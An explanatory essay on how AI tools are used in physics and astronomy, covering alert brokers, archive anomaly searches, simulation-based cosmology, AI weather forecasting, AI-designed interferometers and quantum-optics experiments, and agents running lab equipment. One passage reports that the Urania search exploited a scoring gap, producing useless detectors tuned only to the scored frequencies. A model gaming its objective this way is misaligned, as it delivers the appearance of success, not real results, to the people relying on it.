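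The Rubin Observatory sent out its first public alerts on 24 February 2026, issuing 800,000 that night, according to EarthSky's *Rubin Observatory launches real-time alert system*. Groff and Suter (2026) report in *NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory launches real-time discovery machine* that the observatory expects the number to reach 7 million a night. The *4th TDAMM Workshop White Paper* (2026) puts the eventual maximum at 10 million a night.

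The volume of alerts in late 2026 varies greatly because Rubin can issue them only where it has templates. The area with templates grew more than tenfold in May, to 1,444 square degrees in the best-covered filter but only 25 in the worst, according to Rubin Observatory's *Observations*. Observing stopped from 15 to 26 November for repairs to the camera's cooling system. The figures in Rubin Observatory's *LSST weekly update (week ending 2026-11-27)* (2026) come almost entirely from the partial night when observing resumed. The telescope made 234 visits to fields, and the alert software processed 17 of them and found 23,301 good sources. Most of the visits used the filter with the fewest templates, which probably explains why the software processed so few.

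No astronomer could read even the February total, so programs called brokers receive the alerts, add information and pass selected ones to researchers. According to the workshop white paper, some existing brokers reach their limit at about a million alerts a night. *A Broker Integrated Algorithm for Gravitational Wave* (2026) describes how a Chilean-led broker, ALeRCE, handles new objects. A neural network uses small images around each object to assign it to one of five classes: supernova, active galactic nucleus (a galaxy's bright centre, powered by a black hole), variable star, asteroid or "bogus". Once the object has more measurements, another classifier sorts it more finely by how its brightness changes. The broker Lasair instead compares positions with catalogues of known objects, as *A Pilot Study to Verify the RR Lyrae Candidates* (2026) explains.

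A five-way classifier has no class for something new, so other filters look for sources that don't fit its classes. *Hostless extragalactic transients in Fink* (2026) describes a search for explosions with no visible galaxy around them, which could come from very faint galaxies or from stars thrown out of their galaxies. The filter runs within Fink, another broker, and discards alerts that match certain catalogues, fits a straight line to the source's motion to remove asteroids, and examines the surrounding image. It found three candidates in the first Rubin alerts. Familiar objects still interfere with such searches. The near-Earth object study found that several detections of one variable star in a night can look like a slow asteroid, and neither of its classifiers could distinguish the two.

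An alert that nobody follows up can still be downloaded later, unlike a rejected collision at the LHC, which is lost, but an explosion can't be observed once it has faded. Paneque, Jobst and colleagues (2026), in *RevolIACT*, point to the neutron-star merger of August 2017, which happened during daylight at MAGIC, a gamma-ray observatory on La Palma. No telescope of MAGIC's type observed the merger until hours later. They propose ten to fourteen small gamma-ray telescopes spread around the world, with AI agents to schedule and coordinate them.

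Follow-up can already be fast. *GOATS* (2026) describes a trial in which astronomers picked out a Rubin alert within seven minutes, and the Gemini telescope was observing the source within 21 minutes of the alert. Brokers had narrowed the options, but astronomers chose the target. The brokers list objects with probable labels, and working out what a strange object is takes further observations and, usually, a physicist.

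### Searching the Hubble archive

The Hubble Space Telescope has taken pictures since 1990, and no one has looked closely at everything in them. O'Ryan and Gómez, astronomers at the European Space Agency, used a program called AnomalyMatch to search almost 100 million small images cut from the Hubble Legacy Archive. The search took two to three days, and they report the results in *Identifying astrophysical anomalies in 99.6 million source cutouts from the Hubble legacy archive using AnomalyMatch* (2025).

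AnomalyMatch trains a neural network on a few images that an astronomer has labelled as normal or anomalous, along with many unlabelled images. The network then ranks the images in the archive, the astronomer corrects its highest-ranked choices, and training resumes. The program therefore finds what that astronomer considers odd, whereas the autoencoders in the CMS trigger measure how badly an event fits ordinary data.

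O'Ryan and Gómez inspected the highest-ranked images themselves and confirmed more than 1,300 anomalies, over 800 of them absent from the scientific literature. The new finds included 417 merging or interacting galaxies, 18 "jellyfish" galaxies trailing streams of gas, and 86 candidate gravitational lenses, in which a massive object bends the light of a galaxy behind it. Astronomers need further measurements, such as the distances to both objects, to confirm a candidate lens.

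Nearly all these objects belong to types that astronomers could already explain, though a few dozen fit no known class. The search succeeded at finding objects, but its value for physics depends on what people do with the larger samples. For example, astronomers can use a gravitational lens to measure the mass of the object bending the light, including its dark matter. The unclassified objects may matter more, but the network only gives them a high score.

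### Estimating the Universe's parameters from simulations

Cosmologists describe the Universe with a handful of numbers, including Ωm, the share of the Universe's energy in matter (about 0.3), and σ8, which measures how strongly matter clumps together. They usually estimate these numbers by reducing a map of galaxies to a few statistics, such as how often pairs of galaxies lie a certain distance apart, and comparing these with theory. The reduction discards information, and theorists often can't write down the probability of a complete map.

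Simulation-based inference gets around this. Researchers pick values for the parameters, simulate a universe that has them, and turn it into the kind of data a telescope would record. They repeat this hundreds or thousands of times with different values. A neural network then learns to work backwards from the data to the parameters. In one common form, it produces an estimate μ and an uncertainty σ for each parameter θ. Training adjusts the network so that, averaged over all the simulations, these two quantities are as small as possible:

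(θ − μ)²  and  ((θ − μ)² − σ²)²

The first pulls μ towards the average of the parameter values that could have produced the data. The second pulls σ² towards the typical squared error. The network immediately returns an answer with an error bar when given a real map, but the error bar covers only the kinds of variation that the simulations contain. If the simulations model the behaviour of gas incorrectly, the network can return a precise but wrong number without warning.

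*Cosmology with one galaxy?* by Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2022) is the best-known example of the method's power and weakness. They trained networks on galaxies from 2,000 simulations, each with a different cosmology and different settings for supernovae and black holes. The input was a list of one galaxy's properties, such as its stellar mass, heavy-element content and maximum rotation speed. From a single simulated galaxy, the networks could infer Ωm to within about 10 percent, but they could not infer σ8.

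This was surprising because one galaxy is a tiny part of the Universe, and cosmologists normally need huge surveys to measure Ωm. The network gave no reason for its estimate, so the researchers looked for one by working out which inputs mattered most. These included the three properties above. The researchers then described what they believed was happening. The simulations held the amount of ordinary matter fixed, so a higher Ωm meant more dark matter. Extra dark matter makes a galaxy spin faster for a given mass of stars, and supernovae and black holes do not produce quite the same combination of changes. The network's result showed the researchers that there was something to explain, and they explained it using what they already knew about how dark matter affects rotation.

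The galaxies came from two sets of simulations, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, which treat gas, stars and black holes differently. Networks trained on one set gave wrong answers for galaxies from the other. Echeverri-Rojas, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues tried again with four simulation codes in *Cosmology with One Galaxy? The ASTRID Model and Robustness* (2023). This time the networks did well on a large fraction of galaxies from unfamiliar codes but failed badly on a small fraction, and removing those outliers improved the results considerably. Part of what the networks had learned therefore probably reflects physics that the codes share. For a real galaxy, however, the true answer is unknown, so nobody can use it to check whether the galaxy is an outlier.

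Ting (2025), in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, calls the general problem domain shift, a systematic difference between the data a network learned from and the data it is used on. One of the most common cases in astronomy is the move from simulations to real observations. A network has to tolerate such differences yet stay sensitive to anomalies that might be new physics. These demands conflict because a network trained to ignore everything that differs between simulations may also ignore a real effect that none of them includes.

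More careful applications have produced real measurements. Jeffrey and colleagues, in *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 results* (2025), used 791 simulations of the whole sky to analyse maps of weak gravitational lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' shapes by the matter in front of them. They added known sources of error to the simulated maps, including gaps in the sky coverage and uncertain distances, and combined a neural network applied directly to the maps with more traditional statistics. Their value for Ωm was about 0.28, in line with other methods. Physicists can trust this value largely because they know what went into the simulations and can compare it with independent estimates. Even a perfect network would be limited by cosmic variance, the uncertainty that comes from having only one observable Universe.

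Researchers have also begun to use AI agents on such problems. In *Beyond AI as Assistants*, Xu and Borrett (2026) used one system to write and repeatedly improve programs that detect lensing maps unlike those in the training set. Detecting such maps is a partial defence against domain shift. The system's score rose over successive attempts, though the unfamiliar maps were simulated.

Xu and Borrett gave another system public maps of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the Universe, from the Atacama Cosmology Telescope, without setting it a goal. It chose to check how well maps at different frequencies agree and identified scales at which they seemed to diverge. Its diagnostics had reference limits at multipoles of 1,200 and 1,500, where a higher multipole means finer detail on the sky. The telescope's own team, which knows the instrument and ran far more extensive tests,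 supports using the data up to about 5,000. Xu and Borrett advise much caution with the agents' findings and thank the team for pointing out that an earlier draft presented them misleadingly.

### Weather forecasts learned from observations

Weather satellites give AI systems data about the atmosphere, which people understand well and can check forecasts against every day. Conventional forecasting starts with an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, then solves the equations of motion, heat and moisture step by step. GraphCast and similar networks replace the second stage, but they learn from reanalyses, which reconstruct past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model. Their training data therefore already contains much of the physics.

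GraphDOP, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), does not use reanalysis. Alexe, Boucher and colleagues introduced it in *GraphDOP* (2024). It learns to predict later measurements from earlier ones, using data such as the intensity of microwaves and infrared light that satellites record, and readings from weather stations and balloons. It has no built-in formula relating the radiation that reaches a satellite to air temperature, so it must learn this relationship from correlations between instruments. Its forecasts showed useful skill up to five days ahead.

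Aardvark Weather, which Allen, Markou and colleagues describe in *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (2025), also goes straight from observations to a forecast, though its training used reanalysis. Although it uses only a small fraction of the observations that forecasting centres use, its global forecasts beat those of the main American physics-based model for many variables and lead times. They came close to ECMWF's more accurate physics-based forecasts but did not generally match them. Its local forecasts of temperature and wind were useful up to ten days ahead.

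Researchers have looked at individual cases to see whether a network has learned how the atmosphere behaves, because a good average score does not show this. In *Learning Coupled Earth System Dynamics with GraphDOP* (2025), Boucher, Alexe and colleagues examined Hurricane Ian, which cooled the sea surface by stirring up cold water. The GraphDOP network reproduced the cooling, although it contains no separate ocean model. It also forecast a rapid freezing of Arctic sea ice. These cases suggest that it has learned some of the links between air, sea and ice. However, the researchers chose cases where those links were important, so the results don't show how often the network gets them wrong.

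Experiments on networks trained with reanalysis go further by creating situations that never occurred. Hakim and Masanam, in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2024), added artificial disturbances to the atmosphere in Pangu-Weather, a network from Huawei. When they heated a patch of the tropics, the network produced waves and winds much like those that theory predicts. Selz and Craig found a failure in the same network in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023). In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow very fast at first, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. In Pangu-Weather they grew much too slowly, so someone who relied on the network alone would conclude that the weather is more predictable than it is.

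In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether the AI weather model FourCastNet could extrapolate. They trained versions of it on data without any category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, then tested them on real category 5 storms. These versions could not forecast the strongest storms accurately, but their everyday forecasts were as good as before, so an ordinary accuracy score would not have revealed the problem. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found a similar weakness. ECMWF's physics-based model forecast record heat, cold and wind better than several leading AI models, which tended to predict values too close to those in their training data.

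FourCastNet did better when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean basin. It could then forecast category 5 storms there with some skill, having learned from such storms elsewhere. So the network had not just memorised local weather but learned something about intense cyclones that holds across oceans. The equations of fluid motion, by contrast, apply even to a storm stronger than any on record, and a forecaster who knows them can explain why it strengthens.

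## AI systems that design and run experiments

AI systems now design physics equipment for people to build, and they also run experiments on existing equipment. Some of the designs baffled the physicists who first saw them, so they are small-scale examples of a machine producing something useful that people can't follow.

### How a program searches for a detector

A gravitational-wave detector such as LIGO is an interferometer. A partly reflecting mirror, called a beamsplitter, divides a laser beam between two four-kilometre arms at right angles. Mirrors send the light back, and the two beams interfere where they meet. A passing gravitational wave changes the difference between the arms' lengths, which changes the combined light. Extra mirrors build up the light and the signal.

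One laser and eight mirrors or beamsplitters can be arranged in more than a billion layouts, according to Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*. Each layout also has its own distances, reflectivities and laser powers. A program can't try them all, and it can't move gradually between layouts because each part is either present or absent.

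Krenn and colleagues solved this with a single large template that contains a vast number of layouts as special cases. The template is a square grid of cells, each with a beamsplitter surrounded by four mirrors. Light enters the grid from three sides, and a detector reads the fourth. Raising a mirror's transmission until it lets all the light through effectively removes it from the design. Choosing a layout then means setting numbers, up to 187 for a three-by-three grid and 463 for a five-by-five grid.

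A simulator called Finesse calculates how well each design would work at 100 different frequencies. The search program, Urania, combines the results into a score called a loss. Written so that lower is better, it has this form:

loss = ∫ log N(f) df + αD + βB

N(f) is the noise at frequency f divided by the detector's response to a gravitational wave, so it is small for a sensitive detector. D penalizes too much laser power passing through the optical parts, B penalizes too much light on the final detector, and α and β set how much the penalties count.

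Urania lowers the loss by following its gradient. It estimates how the loss would change if each number changed slightly, shifts all the numbers together in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this until small changes no longer improve the design. A single search can get stuck on a mediocre design that only a large change would improve, so Urania runs a thousand searches in parallel from different starting points, favours better designs when it picks new starting points, and adds small random disturbances. Other routines remove parts that make no difference. The search used about 1.5 million processor-hours, and the designs improved in jumps separated by long periods of almost no improvement.

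The loss function does not reward symmetry, simplicity or ease of explanation. The search also exploits any gap in what people ask for. When the researchers scored designs at fewer than 100 frequencies, Urania produced useless detectors with very narrow resonances at exactly those frequencies.

Urania found the designs that Smidt describes, at least 50 in all. Every one beat Voyager, a proposed next-generation version of LIGO, even after the researchers tuned Voyager's parameters for each purpose. The best all-purpose design was up to 4.2 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager. The best design for studying the aftermath of neutron-star mergers was 4.1 times as sensitive on average. A detector that reaches four times as far covers about 64 times the volume of space, so this design could record nearly 70 times as many events.

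These gains exist only in simulation. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a page by Adhikari's group, states that nobody has built any of the designs and lists several kinds of noise the calculations omit. In the original study, random thermal motion in the mirror coatings would have spoiled the simplified designs with very short cavities, so the researchers raised the minimum distance between mirrors from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised again.

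### The three-kilometre ring

The early searches had few constraints and could use thousands of parts spread over hundreds of kilometres. Rana Adhikari, a Caltech physicist who led the team optimising LIGO in the mid-2000s, told Quanta Magazine (*AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*) that the outputs looked like "alien things", with no sense of symmetry or beauty, and that people could not comprehend them.

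The group found ways to clean up the outputs, but the resulting design still looked wrong. Adhikari would have called it ridiculous if a student had proposed it. The design sent the light around an extra three-kilometre-long ring between the main interferometer and the detector. The group took months to understand why this helped. They concluded that it probably relied on a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had pursued experimentally.

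Quanta Magazine doesn't name the Russian theory, but it is very likely *variational readout*. Krenn and colleagues compare the three-kilometre cavity in their all-purpose design to it. *Conversion of conventional gravitational-wave interferometers into QND interferometers* (Kimble, Levin and colleagues, 2000) credits the idea to work by Vyatchanin, Matsko and Zubova in the early 1990s.

The scheme deals with two kinds of noise that come from the light itself. Photons arrive at random, which causes shot noise. They also give the mirrors random pushes, which causes radiation-pressure noise. If P is the laser power, then

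shot noise ∝ 1/P  and  radiation-pressure noise ∝ P

so raising the power reduces one and increases the other. The best compromise for a conventional detector is called the standard quantum limit. But the limit holds only if the two kinds of noise are unrelated. When light pushes a mirror, the mirror's movement leaves a trace in the reflected light, and this links them. A conventional detector measures a property of the light in which the link doesn't show. Variational readout measures a different combination of properties at each frequency, chosen so that the radiation-pressure noise cancels.

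The three Russian theorists didn't know how to build a readout that varied with frequency. Kimble and colleagues showed that it could be done by passing the outgoing light through two long cavities before it reached the detector. They suggested making the cavities four kilometres long, like LIGO's arms, and perhaps triangular. They published this plan, with kilometre-scale loops of light in roughly the same place as in Urania's design, more than twenty years before that design puzzled Adhikari's group.

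Unlike the original, the new design lets a little of the light in the long cavity back into the interferometer, which improves the sensitivity at 30 hertz by a factor of 1.4 compared with a sealed cavity. Adhikari estimated that LIGO would have been 10 to 15 percent more sensitive all along if its builders had known what the program found. That gain is far smaller than the roughly fourfold gains above, which compare complete new designs with Voyager over chosen frequencies.

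The best designs contain what Caltech Experimental Gravity calls "entirely new physics ideas" only in the sense that they use known physics in new ways. The simulator contains the standard equations for light and moving mirrors, so a search inside it can find consequences of those equations that people have missed, but it can't find a new law. Remarkably, Urania rediscovered something like variational readout by adjusting numbers, without any papers as input, and added a modest improvement.

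### Entangling photons that never met

Another of Krenn's programs, PyTheus, designs experiments in quantum optics. Two photons are entangled if measurements on them agree more closely than they could if each photon carried its own fixed properties. Physicists usually entangle particles by making them together. In 1993 Anton Zeilinger and colleagues proposed entanglement swapping, a method for entangling particles that have never interacted. It starts with two entangled pairs, A with B and C with D. A joint measurement on B and C destroys both and leaves A and D entangled.

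*Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022) presents PyTheus as a general tool for designing quantum experiments. PyTheus represents an experiment as a graph (points joined by lines) with adjustable numbers that describe the apparatus. It calculates the quantum state the apparatus would produce, measures how far this is from the state the user wants, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference.

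When Krenn's student Soren Arlt asked the AI system to design an experiment for entanglement swapping, its design looked nothing like Zeilinger's. Krenn told Quanta Magazine, "I was convinced that it must be wrong." The team then analysed the design mathematically and found that it would work. It was also simpler than Zeilinger's, and used a principle from a separate field, the study of interference between several photons.

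Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Entangling independent particles by path identity*, built the experiment at Nanjing University. It has four sources, each of which occasionally emits a pair of photons, and four paths that lead to detectors. The researchers kept only the runs in which one photon arrived on every path. This can happen in two ways: either sources 1 and 2 both fired, or sources 3 and 4 did. The paths overlap so exactly that nothing reveals which pair of sources it was. In the first case the photons on paths 1 and 4 are both vertically polarised, and in the second they are both horizontally polarised. Quantum mechanics combines the two possibilities into one state,

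(|HH⟩ + |VV⟩)/√2

where H and V stand for horizontal and vertical. This is a fully entangled state, although the photons on paths 1 and 4 never come from the same source. The design needs no entangled pairs at the start and no joint measurement.

The experiment produced entangled photons. They scored 2.27 ± 0.08 on a standard test where unentangled particles can score at most 2, and their state matched the ideal one with a fidelity of 0.868, where 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues also showed that the experiment works without detecting one of the two helper photons. The fidelity then fell to 0.614, still above the 0.5 needed to prove entanglement in this test.

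Again, the main idea was already in print. Zou, Wang and Mandel reported in 1991 that two light beams can become linked when nobody can tell which crystal a photon came from, and *Entanglement by Path Identity* (2016) turned this into a general method for creating entanglement. PyTheus added a use for the method that specialists hadn't expected. Wang and colleagues believe the result overturns a long-held view of what it takes to entangle independent particles, so people learned some physics from the design as well as a laboratory technique.

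### Agents at an optical bench

Urania and PyTheus search only within a simulation. In *End-to-end autonomous scientific discovery on a real optical platform* (2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues at Zhejiang University connect AI agents to real equipment. Their Qiushi Discovery Engine uses a screen of more than two million pixels to shape the light wave of a laser beam. The light then passes through a diffuser, which scrambles it into a grainy pattern called speckle, and cameras record the result.

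Four agents share the work. The Lead Investigator forms hypotheses and plans, the Method Builder turns theory into procedures, the Experimentalist runs code and takes measurements, and the Critical Reviewer looks for weaknesses in the evidence. They don't follow a fixed order, so the work can return to planning after a failed measurement. After each step, the agent that performed it writes a short record of what it tried, what it found, what remains doubtful and what should happen next. The next agent reads condensed versions of these records because the full history would be too much for a language model to process. Other agents search the literature and check evidence on request.

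In the first of three studies, the researchers gave Qiushi a published paper and asked it to repeat the experiment on different equipment. Qiushi had to measure a diffuser's transmission matrix, a table of numbers that gives the light coming out for any light going in, and use it to focus light through the diffuser. It succeeded in 50 steps and about six hours. The Critical Reviewer then judged that the data didn't support a stronger claim about reconstructing images. The agents ran another experiment to check, got a negative result and limited the claim.

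The second study tested a recent theory about coherence, which is roughly how orderly a light wave is. The theory predicts that less coherent light has a narrower range of possible transmission through a system than more coherent light. The bench could produce only fully coherent light, so Qiushi measured a transmission matrix and used it to calculate how partly coherent light would be transmitted. The results matched the prediction in every case where the theory can rank the two kinds of light by coherence. Yang and colleagues call this the first experimental validation of the prediction, but it is a weaker test than sending partly coherent light through the diffuser, because much of the result follows from the mathematics once the matrix is known.

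For the third study, the researchers gave Qiushi only a broad theme, optical computing for artificial intelligence. The run lasted 206 steps over about 21.5 hours, used 3,242 language model calls and 1,242 tool calls, and produced 163 research notes. Qiushi first explored using the diffuser to turn a single input into a pattern of features. At step 39 it judged that this was too close to existing work and proposed combining two inputs instead. It then explored two other directions before spending the last 44 steps refining the two-input idea, which the researchers call *optical bilinear interaction*.

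Suppose that two light waves, each carrying one input, reach a point on the camera after scattering. Call their contributions there a and b, complex numbers that record each wave's strength and phase. A camera measures only the brightness of the sum. If the second wave is shifted by a phase φ, the brightness is

I(φ) = |a + e^{iφ}b|² = |a|² + |b|² + 2 Re(e^{iφ}a*b)

where a* is the complex conjugate of a and Re means the real part. The first two terms depend on one input each, but the last depends on both. Measuring at four phases a quarter of a cycle apart makes it possible to cancel the first two terms:

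a*b = ¼ {[I(0) − I(π)] + i[I(3π/2) − I(π/2)]}

The result is a product of the two waves at every point on the camera. Doubling either wave doubles the result, which is roughly what "bilinear" means. Transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, use a similar calculation called attention. A transformer turns each piece of text into lists of numbers and multiplies the lists for two pieces to measure how relevant one is to the other. The diffuser multiplies with light, but its scrambling is fixed, whereas a transformer learns how to form its lists.

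Qiushi tested the idea on two tasks. The first, XOR, was to determine whether two inputs differ. The optical products solved it, which no method that only adds up separate contributions from each input can do. The second task used eight words or other "tokens". The products preserved three kinds of information about each pair, while each of two simpler methods lost at least one.

The physical mechanism that Yang and colleagues describe as previously unreported uses old physics. The product is the ordinary interference term between two waves, and taking readings at several phases is a standard way to extract it. Their paper cites a 2019 design by Hamerly and colleagues for optical neural networks that multiply signals at a light detector, and a 2020 system that computes with scattered light. The combination and its link to attention may well be new. It is better described as an invention than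 as a discovery about nature, and a student of optics could check the derivation in a few minutes.

A second system produced a similar idea. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Socratic agents for autonomous scientific discovery in high-dimensional physical systems*, asked agents what else their optical-fibre microscope could do. The agents proposed that the speckle of light scattered back from an object could serve as a compact code for identifying it. One agent, assigned to question the others, objected that the speckle might record little more than overall brightness. The agents then set three criteria for a useful code and met them. A classifier working from the codes recognised handwritten digits 77 percent of the time. A human scientist supervised and could veto unsafe steps.

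### Lasers, X-rays and rubidium atoms

Other agents do more routine work. The quantum computer company QuEra controls individual atoms with lasers that must stay at precise frequencies. When a laser drifts too far, a specialist may need five to ten minutes to restore it. *Anthropic's Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls* (Gonzales, 2026) describes how Claude experimented on a test laser, learned from hundreds of failures and wrote a control program. The program recovered the laser in 695 of 700 trials covering seven kinds of fault, usually in under six seconds. It is conventional software, so engineers can read it, and it runs without Claude.

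QuEra's *AI Laser Locking for Quantum Computers* reports that Claude also cut the laser's noise to a fifth of its earlier level. A Russian account, *ИИ научился настраивать квантовый компьютер, и делает это гораздо быстрее человека* (2026), adds that Claude found and fixed a defect that manual calibration had missed. Claude did all this on a test bench, and QuEra has not yet put the system on a working quantum computer.

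In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) used a team of Claude agents at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Over three sessions and more than 50 hours, the agents mapped how tiny rods pack together in thin films. One ran the X-ray instrument, another analysed the data, and a third used a statistical model to choose where to measure next. A scientist set the objectives and sometimes changed them, for example from finding the strongest signal to finding the boundary of a region.

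The team kept every message, so the researchers could trace who had contributed what. About half of all decisions and 59 to 68 percent of error corrections drew on more than one participant. Such a record lets people reconstruct why the agents chose a measurement, which is difficult from the data alone.

At Yale, Logan Wright's group studies how laser pulses of different shapes affect a rubidium atom. Claude controls the pulses and collects the data, and can do a week's worth of human work in a night, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*. Wright expects that an AI system will soon design an experiment that people can't comprehend. The rubidium experiment isn't an example of this, because people chose the atom, the laser and the question.

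### Who sets the problem

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Bisht, Kumar and colleagues accept that AI agents are useful collaborators but argue that current ones can't make discoveries in natural science on their own. In the successes they examine, people specified the problem, provided the data and decided what would count as success. They attribute this limitation to how developers train the systems, so they don't expect larger models to fix it.

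Scientific papers leave out most failed experiments and much practical laboratory knowledge, so a model trained on them doesn't learn which approaches people tried and abandoned. Further training pushes models towards answers that human judges prefer. When Bisht and colleagues asked twelve leading models for hypotheses in two sciences, the models gave similar answers. The researchers fear that such a model would dismiss a result that contradicts the consensus. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a crystal pattern with fivefold symmetry, which accepted theory ruled out. Many scientists rejected the finding for years, and a model trained on their papers would probably have rejected it too.

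They make an exception for mathematics, where a proof checker can find an error within seconds. Making a new battery material can take months, and someone must still interpret the result. They expect autonomous discovery to be harder when feedback is slower and less complete.

Most of the cases here support the objection. Krenn and colleagues write that their method needs a very large search space, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator and a well-defined objective, and people supplied all three. QuEra's engineers set the limits of the experiment and defined what counted as a successful recovery. John Sous, another Yale physicist, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem but says that interesting physics begins with something confusing.

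In the open-ended runs on optical benches, the agents chose the phenomenon, the measurement and the test of success from a prompt of a sentence or a broad theme. People had built the benches, but the agents still did more than the objection allows for. Optical measurements are quick, though, so in speed these experiments are closer to mathematics than to battery chemistry. The two systems also had similar equipment, and both came up with ideas for turning scattered light into inputs for machine learning, as one would expect from models that favour popular themes.

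Neither run produced a measurement that known physics couldn't explain, so neither tested whether agents would recognise one. Researchers have begun to test this in simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws. On real equipment, agents have shown that they can find a problem of their own, but not that they can tell a new phenomenon from a fault in the apparatus.

### Which designs people came to understand

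The designs that puzzled physicists came from numerical searches, and the agents' experiments were easier to follow. A language-model agent plans in words and borrows from published work, while a search like Urania's adjusts numbers to improve a score.

Physicists have explained the puzzling designs that they studied closely. Explaining the three-kilometre ring took them months. A mathematical analysis was enough to settle whether the PyTheus design would work, and a later laboratory test had taken place by December 2024, about three years after Krenn's team began using the program.

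Krenn and colleagues explain two further detectors. The first, for supernovae, places a 17-metre cavity with 10-gram mirrors inside a larger loop of light. Light pressure easily moves such small mirrors, and their motion amplifies the gravitational-wave signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. The researchers recognised this as a new form of the *optical spring*, in which light pressure acts on a mirror like a spring. The second, for the aftermath of neutron-star mergers, was the least intuitive of the three. The researchers simplified it to get a design they could follow, and the version they explain is half as sensitive as the program's original.

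The paper gives no such full explanation for the nearly fifty remaining designs, though in most of those the researchers looked at, lasers feed the arms from the side. Hanks, covering the paper's April 2025 publication in The Debrief, described many of the tricks as still baffling. Physicists may not have spent months on each design, so this isn't evidence that the designs are beyond human grasp in principle. At two months per design, a single team would need about eight years for the whole collection.

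Meanwhile, the searches are getting faster. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to imitate the slow simulator, so that they need the simulator only to check promising designs. Their program finds better designs in hours than the older method finds in five days. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) extends the search to choices that a program can't vary smoothly, such as materials. If explaining a design still takes months, more and more designs will be beyond human grasp in practice, because people won't have time to work them out.

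Physicists knew the equations behind these designs, so they could also change one thing in the simulation and see what happened. To check the role of light pressure in the supernova detector, Krenn and colleagues made the simulated mirrors infinitely heavy, so that light couldn't move them, and compared the results. If an AI system found an effect in a real experiment that no known equation describes, nobody could run such a check until someone had worked out the law behind it.

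## Turning a network's predictions into laws people can understand

A formula can fit every measurement so far and still fail on the next one. The planets give a simple example. Measure the size of an orbit, a, in units of the Earth's, and the time a planet takes to go around the Sun, T, in years. The Earth has a = 1 and T = 1, Mars has 1.524 and 1.881, and Jupiter has 5.203 and 11.86. Two formulas fit all three planets to within a tenth of a percent:

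T = a√a  (Kepler's third law, from 1619)

T = 0.2453a² + 1.0621a − 0.3074  (a quadratic curve)

Kepler's law and the quadratic nearly agree between Mars and Jupiter. For the dwarf planet Ceres, at a = 2.77, Kepler's law correctly gives 4.61 years and the quadratic gives 4.52. But for Neptune, at a = 30.07, Kepler's law correctly gives 165 years, while the quadratic gives about 250. For an orbit a quarter the size of the Earth's, the quadratic gives a negative time. Its fit to the first three planets is not evidence for it, because it has three adjustable numbers and can therefore match any three planets, whereas Kepler's law has none in these units.

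Kepler's law predicts but doesn't explain. Newton later derived it from gravity. For a circular orbit, the Sun's pull must be exactly the force that bends the planet's path into a circle:

GMm/a² = m(2π/T)²a,  so  T² = 4π²a³/(GM)

Here M and m are the masses of the Sun and the planet, G sets the strength of gravity, and a is now an ordinary distance. Only the planet's mass cancels, so an orbit of the same size around a star four times as heavy would take half as long. No search of these planets' orbit sizes and periods could have found the effect of the star's mass, because the planets all circle the same star.

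### Searching for formulas

Symbolic regression is an automated search for a short formula that fits data. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes a program that does this by imitating evolution. It builds expressions from variables, constants and operations such as + and ×. In each round it copies the better expressions with small random changes, simplifies the results and adjusts their constants to fit the data.

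A long enough formula can fit anything, including noise, so the search has to weigh error against length. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, measure a formula's complexity by its operations, constants and variables. They take the best formulas at different levels of complexity and choose the one with the highest score:

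score = −Δ log(error) / Δ(complexity)

Δ means the change from the next simpler formula, so a formula scores well if it cuts the error by a large proportion for each added symbol. For the Earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, going from T = a to T = a√a adds three symbols and cuts the average error more than a thousandfold. The best quadratic for these four planets is longer than Kepler's law and has roughly ten times the error. Without Saturn, the quadratic would have scored best, because it can fit three planets exactly.

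The number of possible formulas grows very fast with the number of variables, so Cranmer and colleagues train a neural network first and then fit formulas to its parts. In their network, one function computes a "message" for each pair of objects, the network adds up the messages each object receives, and another function turns the sum into a prediction. If each function has a billion candidate formulas, fitting the two separately means searching about two billion formulas instead of a billion billion combinations.

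They tested this on simulated particles with known forces. When each message could contain 100 numbers, the messages were almost unrelated to the forces. But when training pushed the network to use as few numbers as possible, the messages matched an inverse-square force almost perfectly. Symbolic regression then recovered many, but not all, of the force laws. The network's design made this easier, because it added up a contribution from every pair of particles, which is also how Newton combined forces.

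The team then turned to a problem with no known answer. Dark matter, the unseen matter that makes up about 85 percent of all matter, gathers in clumps called halos. The task was to predict how far the density at each of 215,854 simulated halos exceeds the average. A formula designed by scientists, which adds up the mass of all halos within a fixed distance, had an average error of 0.121. The program found one with an error of 0.0882:

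δ = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M),  where  e = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rⱼ)^C₇)

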